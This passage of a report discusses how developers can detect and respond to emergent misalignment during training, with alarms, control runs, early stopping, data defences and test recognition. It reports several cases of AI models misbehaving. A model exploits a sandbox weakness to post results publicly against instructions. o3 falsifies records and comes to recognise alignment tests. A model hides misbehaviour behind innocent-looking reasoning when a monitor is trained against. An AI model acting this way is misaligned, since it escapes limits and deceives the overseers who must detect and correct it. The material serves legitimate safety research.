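A planned change in the learning rate causes little trouble because the controls follow the same schedule, but an unplanned change, for example after a crash and restart, is a danger.

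Changing the data can also change the measurement, because the local posterior depends on the data used to sample it. Elliott and colleagues found that the same network can give different susceptibilities under different distributions of starting positions. When they changed the mouse's training data to favour one direction, they measured every network on the same uniform distribution, so that a difference between networks could not come from the sampling distribution. A developer should likewise use the same sampling distribution for the whole run.

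The hardest cause of an alarm to rule out is the learning of a harmless skill. The mouse's susceptibilities, for example, were largest just after it had learned what its trainers wanted. Controls trained on good answers learn most of the ordinary skills, but they can't learn a skill that only the bad answers teach, such as writing in a reckless tone. A branch trained on harmless text in that tone would help rule out that skill as the cause.

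Remeasuring an old checkpoint is also useful for behavioural tests, because an unmodified model's score can vary between server instances. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), one such model's score varied by up to about three percentage points.

### Testing behaviour after an alarm

An alarm can be real even if the first behavioural test finds nothing. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. The test asked whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needed. Kaplan compared each model with one trained only on correct advice:

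| Harmful share of training data | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Activation readings rose steadily with the harmful share. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, and even meaningless filler text seemed to hide some of it, so a developer who tested the 75% model only with reasoning on would have dismissed a correct alarm. Like other comparisons of separately trained models, this one doesn't measure lead time, but it shows that a developer should test with reasoning both on and off.

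Kaplan's method also shows how large a change a clean result can rule out. Each model answers every question twice, and the difference between the two sets shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about three points with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge. A developer who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed.

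### Stopping, going back or changing the data

A developer can pause a fine-tuning run with little loss, because the run can resume from the saved checkpoint. Ending the run or returning to an earlier checkpoint loses some training, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much.

Only two of the team's 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed, making seven affected runs. In five of the seven (71%), the team found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. The checkpoints from the other two runs had learned 75% and 87% of the task, and the average across all seven was 93%.

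This is hard for any earlier signal to improve on, because Schreiber and Goldstein used only behavioural tests. In a 40-step run, a developer who notices misalignment five steps late can go back to an earlier step, so an earlier alarm would save only those few steps. It would be more useful in a long, expensive run, or where behavioural tests miss the problem.

The result makes early stopping look somewhat better than it would be in practice, though, because the team chose each safe checkpoint in hindsight, working back from the end of the run. A developer watching the run live would have to act on the first bad result, which could be a chance fluctuation.

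A checkpoint that passes the test may also retain some of the tendency. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code model and 74% for the fully trained one. Across three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 21 to 27% for the secure-code model and 52 to 53% for the fully trained one. Going back to an earlier checkpoint had removed most of the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1, but much of it remained hidden in Qwen3-235B. A branching test could help by showing how far back the developer must go to find a checkpoint that responds to bad data no more strongly than the controls do.

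Early stopping fails when the task itself is close to the unwanted behaviour. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the general alignment test. Eleven had a safe checkpoint, but it came within the first four steps. None had completed 90% of its learning by then, as measured by the fall in training loss, so stopping there amounts to abandoning the task.

The remaining choice is to change the training. If the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with the same data and settings, the model will probably develop the unwanted behaviour again. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They did this because OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave them no intermediate checkpoints, and they tried only one reduced rate.

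Developers can also mix other data into the training set. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. One keeps the model's outputs close to those of a safe model, and another does the same for its internal features. The third adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training, and the fourth mixes in examples from a general instruction dataset. The fourth worked best overall when they chose examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. They judged the defences partly by whether the model still learned its narrow task, so this approach may suit a developer who cannot discard the bad examples.

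UK AISI lists as an open question whether one intervention at a critical moment is enough or whether training needs continuous correction. Until someone answers it, a developer who changes the data should treat the rest of training as a new run, with new controls and a new alarm level.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes whenever its behaviour does. Shifts in the data mixture, which occasionally cause false alarms in fine-tuning, therefore occur throughout training. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on how transitions behave under these conditions.

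This complicates a branching test, because two copies that differ slightly at first will collect different experience, which can make them differ more. The measured response then combines the model's sensitivity with the effects of its new data. The developer may want to measure this combined effect, since the main run has the same feedback, but the result will vary more between repeats.

Sampling methods can avoid collecting new data by reweighting old attempts. Elliott and colleagues weight each recorded attempt by the ratio of its probability under the changed model to its probability under the original model, so an attempt that becomes twice as likely counts twice. In long tasks, these ratios become unmanageable. If each action becomes 1% more likely, a 100-action attempt counts 2.7 times, while a 1,000-action attempt counts about 21,000 times and can dominate the estimate.

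There are more kinds of perturbation to choose from than in fine-tuning. Elliott's framework covers small changes to the starting situations, the rewards and how the environment responds to actions. Changing the rewards seems the most relevant to reward-seeking, though the contrastive-belief tests on o3 instead changed what the model believed about its grader.

Benign controls are also harder to build, because there are no good answers to substitute. The closest equivalent would be to run the same tasks with a grader that the model cannot exploit, but a developer who had such a grader would use it in the main run.

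### Frontier models

A low-compute reading takes up a smaller share of total compute as training gets larger. A pre-training step may process millions of tokens, so running a few hundred prompts every thousand steps adds almost no compute. Controls are the problem, because nobody will train 20 extra copies of a frontier model to set an alarm level.

Developers could take controls from smaller models, previous runs or short benign branches of the current run. The first two options depend on alarm levels transferring between models, and the trait monitor's alarm levels transferred poorly. Short branches avoid this problem but show only what normal training looks like over a short period.

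At this scale, developers have so far acted on observed behaviour rather than internal warnings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so it could post results to a public website, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

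OpenAI also replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Developers could replay such recorded situations at each checkpoint of a later training run, since they would be more realistic probes than invented questions.

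Stopping a large training run is a bigger decision than pausing access to a finished model. But according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning runs until it had better safeguards.

Developers should decide in advance who can make such a decision, since the team running the training has reasons to explain an alarm away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access to a company's internal systems, partly so that they can check a model's alignment throughout its development. A named senior employee would have to respond to their findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

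### When models recognise tests

Behavioural tests may become less reliable during the training that developers want to monitor. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests.

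If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured misalignment can fall while its behaviour outside tests stays the same. The tests would then record the onset of misalignment too late or miss it entirely, and a correct internal alarm would look like a false alarm.

This had not clearly happened in o3 at that stage. In the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined closely, misaligned actions mostly stayed as common or became more common. But between the end of this training and release, in a test where the model could falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight or rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which.

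A model's writing is therefore a poor measure of what it recognises. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of the open model OLMo 3, in which written awareness of tests was negligible during pre-training, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo Research found written awareness of tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol could be recognising tests less often, or only mentioning them less often.

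Kaplan's experiments provide some contrary evidence, since the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much drift as the others. But the experiments used small models and deliberately harmful training, and Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

### Training against the alarm

If a developer trains a model with a penalty that applies whenever a signal of bad behaviour rises, the model can lower the penalty either by improving or by changing in ways that the signal doesn't detect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against written reasoning or activation probes may teach a model to avoid detection. Kaplan cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

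Choosing between runs creates a weaker version of the same pressure. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to the training data, of which ten remove the problem and five only hide it from the monitor. If the developer keeps every change that silences the alarm, a third of the kept changes will leave the problem in place.

The persona-vector defence that Kaczér's team tested creates a similar conflict, since readings from a monitor that uses the same vector may no longer indicate what they did before. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor and one set of behavioural tests out of all training and selection decisions, and using them only to check the result. Each time a failed check leads to more changes, the held-out monitor influences selection too, so developers will eventually need a new one.
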